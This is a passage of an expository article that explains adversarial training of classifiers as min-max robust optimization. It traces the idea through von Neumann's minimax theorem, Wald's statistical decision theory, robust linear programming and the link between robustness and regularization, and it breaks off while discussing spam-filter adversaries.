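# Min-max robust optimization as the formal basis of adversarial training

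## The objective: training against the worst allowed perturbation

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model to keep its answers the same when its inputs are changed slightly and deliberately. For each training input, a program searches for the change that hurts the model most, within limits the developer has fixed beforehand, and then adjusts the model to do better on the changed input. Researchers usually write this as a min-max problem, with a maximization over input changes inside a minimization over models. Many later papers take the formula from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which borrowed its form from robust optimization, the study of decisions that must hold up under the worst data in a stated set. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) still ranks the method among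 the most effective defenses against such manipulation.

### Ordinary training

A classifier is a function that takes an input $x$, such as an image stored as a list of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed list ("cat", "truck"). A neural network's answer depends on a long vector of adjustable numbers, the parameters $\theta$. Developers train the network by choosing $\theta$ using a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when the network does badly on input $x$, whose correct label is $y$.

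What the developer would like to make small is the risk, the expected loss over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of labelled inputs the classifier might meet. We don't know $\mathcal{D}$, so we can't compute the risk. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya, 2019) describes the usual workaround, which is to assume that the training examples are independent draws from $\mathcal{D}$ and minimize the average loss over them. This average is called the empirical risk, and minimizing it is called empirical risk minimization.

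Gradient descent performs the minimization. The gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the training program repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L$, where $\eta$ is the step size. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples (stochastic gradient descent).

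The natural loss for classification is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. But it is flat almost everywhere and jumps where the answer flips, so its gradient gives no direction to move in. Developers therefore train on a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. The common one is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 2.3 when it is 0.1. In course notes from the University of Cambridge, the lecturer makes this substitution and then says to "cross our fingers and hope to do well in evaluation".

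A cross-entropy below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) guarantees a right answer, because the correct label then has more than half the probability and no other label can be more probable. With only two labels, a cross-entropy above 0.69 guarantees a wrong answer.

### Adversarial examples and the threat set

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. In one well-known demonstration, a network labels a photograph of a pig an airliner after a change too small for the eye to notice. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, until it classified 99.2% of unaltered test images correctly. A one-step attack cut its accuracy to 6.4%.

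Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues argue in their lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (2018), that this is unsurprising. Empirical risk minimization rewards good average behavior on inputs drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, but its objective does not include the points right next to those inputs, which an attacker can search.

To train against such an attacker, the developer first has to write down what the attacker may do. The threat set $S$ is the set of perturbations $\delta$ that an adversary may add to an input, turning $x$ into $x+\delta$. The size of the set is the budget, $\varepsilon$. Two threat sets dominate the literature, and both are balls around zero:

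- The $\ell_\infty$ ball contains every $\delta$ whose coordinates all lie between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Each coordinate has its own allowance, and the adversary may use all the allowances at once. The shape is a cube.
- The $\ell_2$ ball contains every $\delta$ with $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le \varepsilon$. This is ordinary distance, and all the coordinates draw on one shared allowance.

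Image files store the brightness of each pixel, in each of three colors, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and programs commonly rescale this to the range from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 on the rescaled values therefore equals 8 steps on the stored scale. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, uses this budget in the $\ell_\infty$ ball for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs. The adversary may shift all $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ values in an image at once, each by up to 8 steps, so a stored value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108.

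The same perturbation has $\ell_2$ length $(8/255)\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$, so an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.5 would exclude it. But that ball allows the adversary to move all 3,072 values by a little over 2 steps each, or to move a single value by half its range (about 127 steps). The $\ell_\infty$ ball excludes the single-value change, so neither ball contains the other.

The developer chooses the perturbation set $S$, and the data do not determine that choice. Mądry and colleagues wanted $S$ to capture which images look alike to a person. They used the $\ell_\infty$ ball and called for better notions of similarity. Zhao (2026) cautions in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a robustness guarantee may depend on a threat model with no basis in natural distribution shift, the ordinary drift between training data and the data a model later receives.

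### The formula, term by term

With a loss and a threat set in hand, the objective of adversarial training is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The term $L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ is the loss on the perturbed input, computed with the original label, which stays the same because the perturbation is supposed to be too small to change the correct label. The term $\max_{\delta\in S}$ takes the largest loss that any allowed perturbation of that input can produce. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages these worst-case losses over the data distribution. The result, $\rho(\theta)$, is the model's robust risk, and $\min_\theta$ picks the parameters that minimize it.

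The maximum is inside the average, so the adversary may choose a different $\delta$ for each input, knowing both the input and the model. An adversary who had to use one perturbation for all inputs would be weaker. If $S$ contains only the zero perturbation, the formula reduces to the ordinary risk. Whenever $S$ contains zero, the robust risk is at least as high as the ordinary risk.

The inner maximization is the attacker's problem of finding the worst $\delta$ for a fixed model. The outer minimization is the problem of the defender, the person training the model, who adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the robust risk. Attacker and defender are roles in a game, and during training one program plays both. It draws a batch, searches for a bad perturbation of each input, and updates $\theta$ on the perturbed batch. The search usually uses projected gradient descent, which takes repeated gradient steps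 on the input, projecting back onto $S$ after each.

### Worst loss, worst-case accuracy and random noise

Three quantities are easy to confuse: the worst-case loss on an example, whether any perturbation in the threat set makes the model wrong, and the average loss under random noise. A toy example with one input, two possible labels, two candidate models, and a threat set of three perturbations shows how they differ. The perturbation $\delta_1$ leaves the input unchanged. The entries are invented cross-entropy losses.

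| Model | $\delta_1$ (no change) | $\delta_2$ | $\delta_3$ | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Model A has the lower loss on the unchanged input (0.1 versus 0.4) and the lower average loss when one of the three perturbations is drawn at random (0.4 versus 0.5). Model B is better under the min-max objective because its worst loss is 0.6, compared with 1.0 for model A.

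Accuracy leads to the same conclusion in this case. Model A is wrong under $\delta_3$, where its loss is above 0.69, and model B is right under all three perturbations. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) defines a robust version of the zero-one loss, which is 1 if any allowed perturbation leads to a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. This loss is 1 for model A and 0 for model B.

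Over several inputs, though, minimizing the robust risk of a surrogate loss is not quite the same as maximizing worst-case accuracy. Suppose one model has worst-case losses of 0.75 and 0.75 on two inputs, and another has 0.1 and 2.0. The first has the lower average loss (0.75 against 1.05), but it can be fooled on both inputs, while the second can be fooled on only one.

Random noise is even further from the worst case. Replacing the maximum in the formula with an average over random perturbations gives a form of data augmentation. Robey and colleagues trace this method back to 1992 and report that it fails to make classifiers robust enough to small perturbations. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, calculated how much larger random noise must be than a worst-case perturbation to change a classifier's answer. Suppose the nearest point at which a linear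 classifier changes its answer lies at $\ell_2$ distance $r$ from the input. In $d$ dimensions, a random perturbation has only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length in the direction of that point. Random noise must therefore have length of order $\sqrt{d}\,r$ to change the answer, while an adversary needs only $r$. For a CIFAR-10 image, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55. They proved a similar result for nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary (the surface where the answer changes) curves only gently, and found that it matched the behavior of deep networks in their experiments.

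### Who moves first

In a min-max problem, the minimizing player chooses first, and the maximizing player responds knowing that choice. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, stress that adversarial training is a sequential game of this kind, in which one player picks a classifier and the other then picks noise to undermine it.

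The order of moves affects the result, as the toy table shows. If the defender moves first, the best choice is model B, the attacker replies with $\delta_2$, and the loss is 0.6, which is the min-max value. If the attacker moves first, the best choice is $\delta_3$, the defender replies with model B, and the loss is 0.5, which is the max-min value. Against $\delta_1$ or $\delta_2$, the defender would reply with model A and lose only 0.1. Yu (2021), in *Minimax*, gives the general rule, weak duality, that the min-max value is never below the max-min value, since moving second can only help. In the reversed game, the attacker fixes a perturbed dataset and the defender then fits a model to it, which is easier for the defender than releasing a model that attackers can study.

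A saddle point is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by moving alone. Writing $f(\theta,\delta)$ for the loss, the pair $(\theta^*,\delta^*)$ is a saddle point if, for every $\theta$ and every allowed $\delta$,

$$f(\theta^*,\delta)\ \le\ f(\theta^*,\delta^*)\ \le\ f(\theta,\delta^*).$$

The toy table has no pair of choices where neither player gains by switching. From model B and $\delta_2$, the defender gains by switching to model A. The attacker then switches to $\delta_3$, the defender returns to model B, and the attacker returns to $\delta_2$, which restarts the cycle. If model B's loss under $\delta_2$ were 0.45 instead of 0.6, the cycle would stop at model B and $\delta_3$, and the loss would be 0.5 whichever player moved first.

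(A warning about terms. Mądry and colleagues call their objective a "saddle point problem", and the label was still in use in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025). It is a name for the min-max form and does not imply that a saddle point exists; according to *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023), the game without randomized moves does not always have one. As Yu points out, "saddle point" also has an unrelated-looking meaning in calculus, a point where the gradient vanishes and the function curves up in some directions and down in others.)

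The objective still makes sense without a saddle point. Jin and colleagues show that a best first move and a worst-case reply to it exist whenever the payoff function is continuous and both players choose from closed and bounded sets.

### What a small robust risk rules out

A defense built around one known attack may fail against the next. The 2018 lecture notes describe a "cottage industry" of such ad hoc defenses, which other researchers repeatedly broke, often very quickly. The min-max objective avoids this problem because the maximum is taken over every perturbation in $S$. If the robust risk is small, then for most inputs no allowed perturbation fools the model, even one found by an attack not yet invented.

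With cross-entropy loss, a wrong answer means that the correct label had a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least 0.69. The share of inputs on which some allowed perturbation succeeds is therefore at most $\rho(\theta)/0.69$. For example, a robust risk of 0.05 would leave at most about 7% of inputs open to attack. The bound covers only perturbations inside $S$, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who rotates the image or goes slightly over budget.

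For a deep network, $\rho(\theta)$ is hard to measure because the inner maximum is hard to compute exactly. Evaluators instead run an attack and report the share of test inputs the model still classifies correctly, called the robust accuracy under that attack. Any attack may miss a perturbation that would have worked, so robust accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy against every allowed perturbation. For one of their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, Mądry and colleagues reported 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of projected gradient descent and 45.8% under twenty, all with a budget of 8/255.

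## Minimax decisions and robust optimization, 1928 to 2009

The min-max form of adversarial training comes from game theory, through statistics and operations research (the mathematics of planning and logistics). Statisticians proposed choosing the decision with the smallest worst-case risk. Operations researchers added sets of values that the data may take, and methods for computing the solution.

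### Von Neumann's theorem

John von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, studied games of strategy, including two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player picks a strategy, a complete plan for the game, without seeing the other's pick. One player can secure at least the max-min value, and the other can hold the result down to the min-max value. When the two values are equal, that value is the result when both play optimally. In the toy game of models A and B, they differ (0.5 and 0.6).

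Von Neumann's remedy was to let the players randomize. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each available move, and the players then care about the expected payoff. Suppose the defender uses model A with probability 0.1 and model B with probability 0.9. The expected loss is $0.1\times0.1+0.9\times0.6=0.55$ under $\delta_2$, $0.1\times1.0+0.9\times0.5=0.55$ under $\delta_3$, and 0.37 under $\delta_1$, so no attack gets more than 0.55. An attacker who chooses $\delta_2$ or $\delta_3$ with equal probability gets 0.55 against either model. Neither side can gain by changing only its own probabilities, so this pair of mixed strategies is a saddle point.

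The minimax theorem guarantees such a pair in every finite game of this kind. With $p_i$ for the defender's probabilities, $q_j$ for the attacker's and $L_{ij}$ for the loss when model $i$ meets attack $j$,

$$\min_{p}\max_{q}\sum_{i,j}p_i\,q_j\,L_{ij}\;=\;\max_{q}\min_{p}\sum_{i,j}p_i\,q_j\,L_{ij}.$$

Randomizing works because any blend of two mixed strategies is again a mixed strategy, and the expected loss is linear in $p$ and linear in $q$. Many accounts, Yu's among them, credit the 1928 paper with this linear case only. Kjeldsen (2001) went through the proof step by step in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* and showed that it covers any continuous payoff that is quasiconvex in the minimizing player's choice and quasiconcave in the maximizing player's choice. Quasiconvex means that if two choices keep the payoff at or below some level, so does every choice between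 them. Quasiconcave means the same for payoffs at or above some level. Later mathematicians loosened the requirements on the players' sets of choices, and by 1958 Maurice Sion needed only one player's set to be closed and bounded.

The order of play can matter when the loss isn't quasiconcave in the attacker's variable. For example, let the defender pick $\theta$ and the attacker $\delta$, both between $-1$ and $1$, with loss $(\theta-\delta)^2$. If the defender moves first, the best choice is $\theta=0$, and the worst-case loss is 1. If the attacker moves first, the defender copies $\delta$ and the loss is 0. Quasiconcavity fails because, at $\theta=0$, the loss is 1 at both ends of the attacker's range and 0 in the middle. If the attacker may choose between $-1$ and $1$ by tossing a coin, the expected loss is $\theta^2+1$, and the value is 1 in either order.

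The theorem doesn't give a method for finding the saddle point. Yu's example is the loss $wz$, where $w$ and $z$ are both between $-1$ and $1$. Its only saddle point is $(0,0)$, yet players who take turns choosing their best replies jump between $-1$ and $1$ forever.

### Wald's game against nature

The mathematician Abraham Wald brought worst-case reasoning into statistics. His 1939 paper treated estimation and hypothesis testing as cases of one general decision problem. His collaborator Jacob Wolfowitz called it "probably Wald's most important single paper", as quoted in the University of St Andrews' online biography *Abraham Wald*.

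The problem has four parts, which Schneeweiss (2005), in *Abraham Wald*, sets out. The data $x$ come from a distribution $s$, the state of nature, which the statistician doesn't know. A decision rule $d$ assigns an action to every data set that might turn up. A loss $W(s,a)$ gives the cost of action $a$ when the state is $s$. The risk of a rule in a given state is its expected loss there:

$$r(s,d)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim s}\big[W(s,d(x))\big].$$

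One rule usually has lower risk in some states and another in others, so the statistician needs a way to compare them. Wald's minimax rule is the $d$ that minimizes the maximum risk, $\max_s r(s,d)$.

Wald (1945), in *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk*, recast this as a two-player game in which the statistician chooses $d$ and Nature chooses $s$. Scholars disagree about how much the 1939 version already owed to von Neumann, according to an essay hosted by the University of St Andrews. Wald did not believe that Nature is hostile, but in his 1950 book *Statistical Decision Functions*, quoted in Giocoli's *From Wald to Savage* (2011), he called it "perhaps not unreasonable" for an experimenter who does not know Nature's choice to act as if Nature wanted to maximize the risk.

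Wald worked on inspection problems during part of the Second World War. In a simple example, a buyer must accept or reject a shipment that is either sound or faulty. A test gives the wrong answer 20% of the time in both cases, and a wrong decision carries a loss of 10.

| Rule | Risk if sound | Risk if faulty | Largest risk | Average risk if 95% are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
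| Follow the test | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Always reject | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9.5 |

The minimax rule is to follow the test. If the buyer knows that 95% of shipments are sound, always accepting is better on average, by 0.5 to 2.

Such knowledge is a prior, a probability distribution over the states. The Bayes rule for a prior is the rule with the lowest average risk under that prior. If the probability of a sound shipment is $\pi$, the lowest average risk the buyer can reach is the smallest of $10(1-\pi)$, 2 and $10\pi$. A least favorable distribution is a prior that makes this lowest average risk as high as possible. Here the highest value is 2, which occurs for every $\pi$ from 0.2 to 0.8.

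The least favorable distribution, $\pi=0.5$, also shows that following the test is minimax. At $\pi=0.5$, no rule, randomized or not, has an average risk below 2. A rule's largest risk is at least its average risk, so no rule has a largest risk below 2, and following the test achieves exactly 2. Wald showed more generally that, under technical conditions such as a bounded loss, a minimax rule exists and is a Bayes rule for the least favorable distribution. He treated the prior as a calculating device and did not assume that Nature draws states at random.

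Adversarial training fits Wald's frame once the maximum moves outside the expectation. Yu makes this step for linear models, though it doesn't depend on linearity. The adversary chooses one function $z$ that assigns an allowed perturbation to every labelled example, and the robust risk becomes

$$\rho(\theta)=\max_{z(x,y)\in S}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,x+z(x,y),y)\big].$$

Each $z$ turns $\mathcal{D}$ into a perturbed distribution. The adversary takes the role of Nature, and the possible states of nature are the distributions produced by moving each input within the threat set. A least favorable distribution is a perturbed version of the data on which the lowest risk any classifier can achieve is as high as possible.

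### The objection that minimax is too pessimistic

Critics called both von Neumann's solution and Wald's rule too defensive. If 95% of shipments are sound, a buyer in the table who follows the test pays four times as much on average as one who always accepts, but the minimax rule does not depend on that percentage.

Leonard Savage, a statistician who had worked in the same wartime group as Wald, reviewed the 1950 book in 1951 and found a worse problem. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, quotes Savage's description of the criterion as "ultrapessimistic" and his complaint that it can make evidence irrelevant. In the shipment example, suppose the buyer now counts the full cost, so that rejecting a shipment costs 10 for a replacement and accepting a faulty one costs 20. Always rejecting costs 10 in both states. Following the test costs 2 if the shipment is sound and $0.8\times10+0.2\times20=12$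 if it is faulty. The minimax choice is now to reject every shipment, whatever the test result. A more accurate but still imperfect test would not change this, because following a test with error rate $e$ costs $10+10e$ in the faulty state.

Savage responded by comparing each cost with the lowest cost the buyer could have achieved in that state. That lowest cost is 0 if the shipment is sound and 10 if it is faulty, since even a buyer who knew the truth would have to pay for a replacement. Subtracting it gives what statisticians now call regret, and the regrets in this example are the numbers in the table. Following the test is the rule with the smallest maximum regret. According to Giocoli, Savage thought that Wald had failed to distinguish cost from regret, which are equal only when the lowest achievable cost is zero in every state.

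Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret in 1954 because deleting an option nobody would have chosen can change which of the remaining options has the smallest maximum regret. Manski accepts the point but doesn't think it matters much, because no alternative is better than a unique minimax-regret choice in every state. He also reports that, for choosing between treatments after a randomized trial, minimax regret comes close to picking the treatment with the better average outcome, while the choice under the plain worst-case criterion commonly doesn't depend on the trial's results.

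Savage defended minimax in one setting, where members of a group hold different beliefs but must act together, because it limits how far the decision goes against any one member's opinion. By 1961 he was calling the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure".

Adversarial training keeps the plain loss, so a version of Savage's complaint applies to it. Suppose two labels are equally common and the adversary's budget is large enough to turn every input into the same gray image. The defender then does best with a model that ignores its input and always gives each label probability one half, for a cross-entropy loss of 0.69.

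### Uncertain constraints

Wald's rule was also hard to compute. Manski counts three nested operations: averaging over the possible data, finding the worst state, and finding the best rule. Operations researchers took on a narrower problem in which they could find the worst case exactly.

Their standard tool is the linear program, which maximizes or minimizes a linear function of decision variables subject to linear constraints. For example, a factory might maximize its output $x$ when each unit of output uses $a$ units of a material and only 10 units of the material are in stock, so that $ax\le10$. If $a=1$, the best output is $x=10$. But $a$ is measured, and the planner may know only that it lies in $[0.8,1.2]$. If $a=1.2$, producing $x=10$ would take 12 units of material, which is more than the factory has. A plan that works for every $a$ in the range must satisfy $1.2x\le10$, and the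 largest such output is about $x=8.33$.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs* (1999), gave the general form. The robust counterpart requires each constraint of the original problem to hold for every data value in an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, without assigning probabilities to those values. They answered the objection that this approach is too pessimistic by pointing to constraints that must not be violated even slightly. For example, a small unplanned force can make a badly designed bridge violently unstable, and a chemical plant can't recombine more of a component than its earlier stages produced.

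A constraint that must hold for every $a$ in a set looks like infinitely many constraints. The NEOS Guide's *Robust Optimization* states the step that reduces them to one: $a^\top x\le b$ holds for every $a\in\mathcal{U}$ exactly when $\max_{a\in\mathcal{U}}a^\top x\le b$. This is an inner maximization, and for a box it has a formula. Let each coefficient $a_i$ lie within $\rho_i$ of its estimate $\hat a_i$. The sum $\sum_i a_ix_i$ is largest when every term is, and each term can be made largest separately: take $a_i=\hat a_i+\rho_i$ if $x_i$ is positive and $a_i=\hat a_i-\rho_i$ if it is negative. Either way the term grows by $\rho_i|x_i|$, so the robust counterpart is

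$$\sum_i\hat a_i x_i+\sum_i\rho_i|x_i|\ \le\ b.$$

With one variable, $\hat a=1$, $\rho=0.2$ and $b=10$, this gives $1.2x\le10$ again. The absolute values do no harm, because the planner can replace each $|x_i|$ with a new variable $u_i$ and require $-u_i\le x_i\le u_i$. The result is still a linear program. (The same calculation turns robust regression and some support vector machines into ordinary training with a penalty on the weights.)

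### The price of robustness

Allen Soyster had published a first version in 1973. He let each column of the coefficient matrix vary in its own convex set and showed that the robust problem is a linear program in which every coefficient takes its largest possible value. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski called this case extremely conservative, since coefficients rarely all take their worst values together. They preferred ellipsoids, which exclude the corners of the box. For a ball of radius $\rho$ around $\hat a$, the worst perturbation points along $x$, and the constraint $a^\top x\le b$ becomes $\hat a^\top x+\rho\lVert x\rVert_2\le b$.

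In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed another way to avoid planning for every coefficient being at its worst at once. The planner picks a number $\Gamma$ and protects the plan against any $\Gamma$ of the coefficients taking their worst values while the others stay at their estimates. The robust problem remains a linear program. Setting $\Gamma$ to zero gives the ordinary problem, and setting it to the number of coefficients gives Soyster's model.

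To compare the sets, suppose the factory makes 100 products from the same 10 units of material. Each product uses 1 unit of material per unit of output, give or take 0.2, and the factory maximizes total output. By symmetry, it should make equal amounts of each.

| Uncertainty set | Material needed in the worst case, for total output $x$ | Largest safe output |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | $x$ | 10 |
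| Ball of radius 0.2 | $1.02x$ | 9.80 |
| Any 25 coefficients at their worst ($\Gamma=25$) | $1.05x$ | 9.52 |
| Box: all 100 at their worst | $1.2x$ | 8.33 |

The output given up for protection, called the price of robustness, ranges from 0.2 units with the ball to 1.67 with the box. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2011) explain in *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* that a planner who knows something about the distribution can also bound the chance of running out of material under each choice of set. Suppose the 100 coefficients vary independently and symmetrically around 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent variables, then puts this chance below 4.4% for the $\Gamma=25$ plan, even though the plan formally protects against only 25 bad coefficients. If a common cause drives all the coefficients up together, the bound does not apply and only the box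 is safe.

### Why convexity made these problems solvable

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's argument uses convexity in two places, the first of which is the outer problem. For each fixed $a$, the plans that satisfy $a^\top x\le b$ form a half-space. The robust plans are the intersection of these half-spaces, so they form a convex set whatever the shape of $\mathcal{U}$. Any local optimum of a linear objective over a convex set is also a global optimum.

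The inner problem is to check whether a proposed plan $x$ is safe. For a fixed $x$, $a^\top x$ is linear in $a$, so if $\mathcal{U}$ is convex, finding the worst $a$ is another convex problem, in which any local optimum is global. If the plan fails the check, the $a$ that makes it fail gives the algorithm a new constraint that rules the plan out. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski called the result the Tractability Principle, which holds that if a computer can handle $\mathcal{U}$ efficiently, it can handle the robust counterpart too. They added that efficiency in theory doesn't guarantee a fast solution to a huge problem, which was one reason to prefer ellipsoids. Ellipsoids lead to conic quadratic programs, which algorithms of the 1990s could already solve at large scale. Their *Robust Convex Optimization* (1998) had applied the same approach to nonlinear convex problems.

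Choosing a plan before seeing the data can still give a worse result than choosing one after seeing even the least favorable data. In one of their examples, two coefficients lie between 0.5 and 1.5 and always add up to 2. The planner must choose nonnegative $x_1$ and $x_2$ with $x_1+x_2=1$, $a_{11}x_1+x_2\ge1$ and $x_1+a_{22}x_2\ge1$. If the coefficients are known, $(1,0)$ works when $a_{11}\ge1$ and $(0,1)$ works otherwise. No single plan works for all of them, because adding the two constraints at their worst cases gives $1.5(x_1+x_2)\ge2$, which contradicts $x_1+x_2=1$. If the data of each constraint vary independently of the others and the possible plans stay within a bounded region, the robust optimum equals the worst of the individual optima. The order of moves then no longer matters, as in von Neumann's theorem.

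### What carries over to neural networks

By 2009 the subject had a textbook, *Robust Optimization* by Aharon Ben-Tal, Laurent El Ghaoui and Arkadi Nemirovski, which Yu cites for the worst-case training objective. The objective applies unchanged to neural networks, with training inputs replacing the uncertain coefficients and the threat set $S$ replacing $\mathcal{U}$. As with an uncertain constraint, it does not require probabilities for the perturbations.

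The methods for solving the problem mostly do not carry over:

- A network's loss is not linear in the perturbation, or even concave. A gradient search over $S$ can stop at a perturbation that is worse than its neighbors but far from the worst, and the box formula no longer applies.
- In a linear program, the planner can fill in a nonconvex uncertainty set until it is convex without changing the answer, because a linear function reaches its maximum at the extreme points. A network's loss may peak in the filled-in part, so the filled-in set is a different problem.
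- The loss is not convex in the parameters $\theta$ either, so the outer minimization loses its guarantee as well.
- With neither kind of convexity, von Neumann's conditions fail, so his theorem no longer guarantees a saddle point.

Some of the calculus still applies, such as Danskin's theorem, which gives the gradient of the worst-case loss once the inner maximum is known exactly. For a deep network, however, finding that exact maximum is usually infeasible.

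## Linear models: when robustness equals regularization, 1997 to 2023

For a linear model, the inner maximum has an exact formula, and substituting it turns the min-max problem into ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. Statisticians call such a penalty regularization and had long used it to stop models from fitting noise. Between 1997 and 2009, researchers found this connection between robustness and regularization first in regression and then in classification. Later work established when the two are equivalent and when they are only similar.

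### The worst perturbation of a linear score

A linear classifier with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$ computes a score $w^\top x+b$, where $w$ contains the weights, and predicts the label matching the score's sign. The margin $m=y(w^\top x+b)$ is positive when the prediction is correct. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the margin and equals $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, known as the logistic loss.

A perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin from $m$ to $m+y\,w^\top\delta$, so the attacker wants $y\,w^\top\delta$ to be as negative as the budget allows. The dual norm measures exactly this. It is the largest inner product that $w$ can have with a vector of norm at most one:

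$$\lVert w\rVert_*=\max_{\lVert u\rVert\le1}w^\top u.$$

The attacker takes the best $u$, scales it by $\varepsilon$ and chooses its sign to oppose the label. The margin then falls by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*$, and no allowed perturbation lowers it further. Since the loss rises as the margin falls,

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ln\!\big(1+e^{-y(w^\top(x+\delta)+b)}\big)=\ln\!\big(1+e^{-(m-\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*)}\big).$$

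For the $\ell_\infty$ ball, the dual norm is $\ell_1$, the sum of the absolute weights, which gives the same box formula as in robust linear programs. For the $\ell_2$ ball, the dual norm is also $\ell_2$.

Take $w=(2,-1,0.5)$, $b=0$, $x=(1,1,2)$ and $y=+1$. The margin is $2-1+1=2$. With a budget of 0.25, the three common balls give these results:

| Threat set | Worst perturbation | Dual norm of $w$ | Margin | Logistic loss |
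|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | $(0,0,0)$ | | 2 | 0.127 |
| $\ell_1$ ball | $(-0.25,0,0)$ | 2 | 1.5 | 0.201 |
| $\ell_2$ ball | $(-0.218,0.109,-0.055)$ | 2.29 | 1.427 | 0.215 |
| $\ell_\infty$ ball | $(-0.25,0.25,-0.25)$ | 3.5 | 1.125 | 0.281 |

In the $\ell_\infty$ ball, the attacker moves every coordinate by the full 0.25 against the sign of its weight. The perturbed input is $(0.75,1.25,1.75)$, and its score is $1.5-1.25+0.875=1.125$. The prediction would flip only if the budget exceeded $2/3.5\approx0.57$.

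For a linear model, the worst perturbation depends on the weights and the label but not on $x$, so an attacker limited to one perturbation per label would do just as much damage. The outer minimization is also easy, because $\lVert w\rVert_*$ is convex in $w$ and a convex loss that decreases with the margin keeps the whole objective convex.

### Robust least squares

Linear regression predicts a number from an input $x$ as $w^\top x$. If the rows of a matrix $X$ are the $n$ training inputs and the vector $y$ holds their targets, the errors of the fit are the residuals $z=y-Xw$. Least squares minimizes their length $\lVert z\rVert_2$ over $w$.

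El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, supposed that the data matrix and the targets are known only up to bounded errors, and they minimized the worst-case residual. In the simplest version, only $X$ contains errors. A matrix $\Delta$ of errors is allowed if the sum of its squared entries is at most $c^2$. The worst case is then

$$\max_{\Delta}\ \lVert y-(X+\Delta)w\rVert_2=\lVert z\rVert_2+c\,\lVert w\rVert_2.$$

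The right-hand side is an upper bound because $\Delta w$ can't be longer than $c\lVert w\rVert_2$, and adding it to $z$ lengthens $z$ by at most that much. The adversary reaches the bound by perturbing each example in proportion to its residual, so that $\Delta w$ points in the same direction as the residual vector $z$. For example, let two examples have residuals 3 and 4, and let $\lVert w\rVert_2=1$ and $c=1$. The adversary perturbs the first example by 0.6 and the second by 0.8. The residuals become 3.6 and 4.8, and the length of $z$ rises from 5 to 6.

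A penalty on $\lVert w\rVert_2$ was already known as Tikhonov regularization, or ridge regression, which usually penalizes the square. Statisticians commonly chose the size of the penalty by trial. El Ghaoui and Lebret could use the bound on the data errors to compute both the penalty and the exact robustness of the solution. Their algorithm takes about as much computation as one singular value decomposition of the data matrix. In the same year, Chandrasekaran, Golub and colleagues (1997) solved a similar problem in *Worst-Case Parameter Estimation with Bounded Model Uncertainties*. They objected that earlier methods such as total least squares set no explicit bound on the errors, and so could correct for larger errors than the data contained.

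### Adversaries in spam filtering

In these regression problems the "adversary" was measurement error, whereas spam filters face real adversaries. *Adversarial classification* (2018) credits Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues with the pioneering treatment, in their 2004 paper of the same title. They modelled filtering as a game in which the spammer loses utility with every change to a message and gains utility if the message gets through.

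They used a naive Bayes spam filter, which scores a message by adding up a number for each word. The number reflects how much more often the word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. Because the score is linear, a spammer who faces the same penalty for each added word does best by adding the words that lower the score most. In the experiment, the spammer gained 20 for a delivered spam message and lost 1 for each added word, which allowed up to 20 added words. The mail came from a linguistics mailing list, with 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages.

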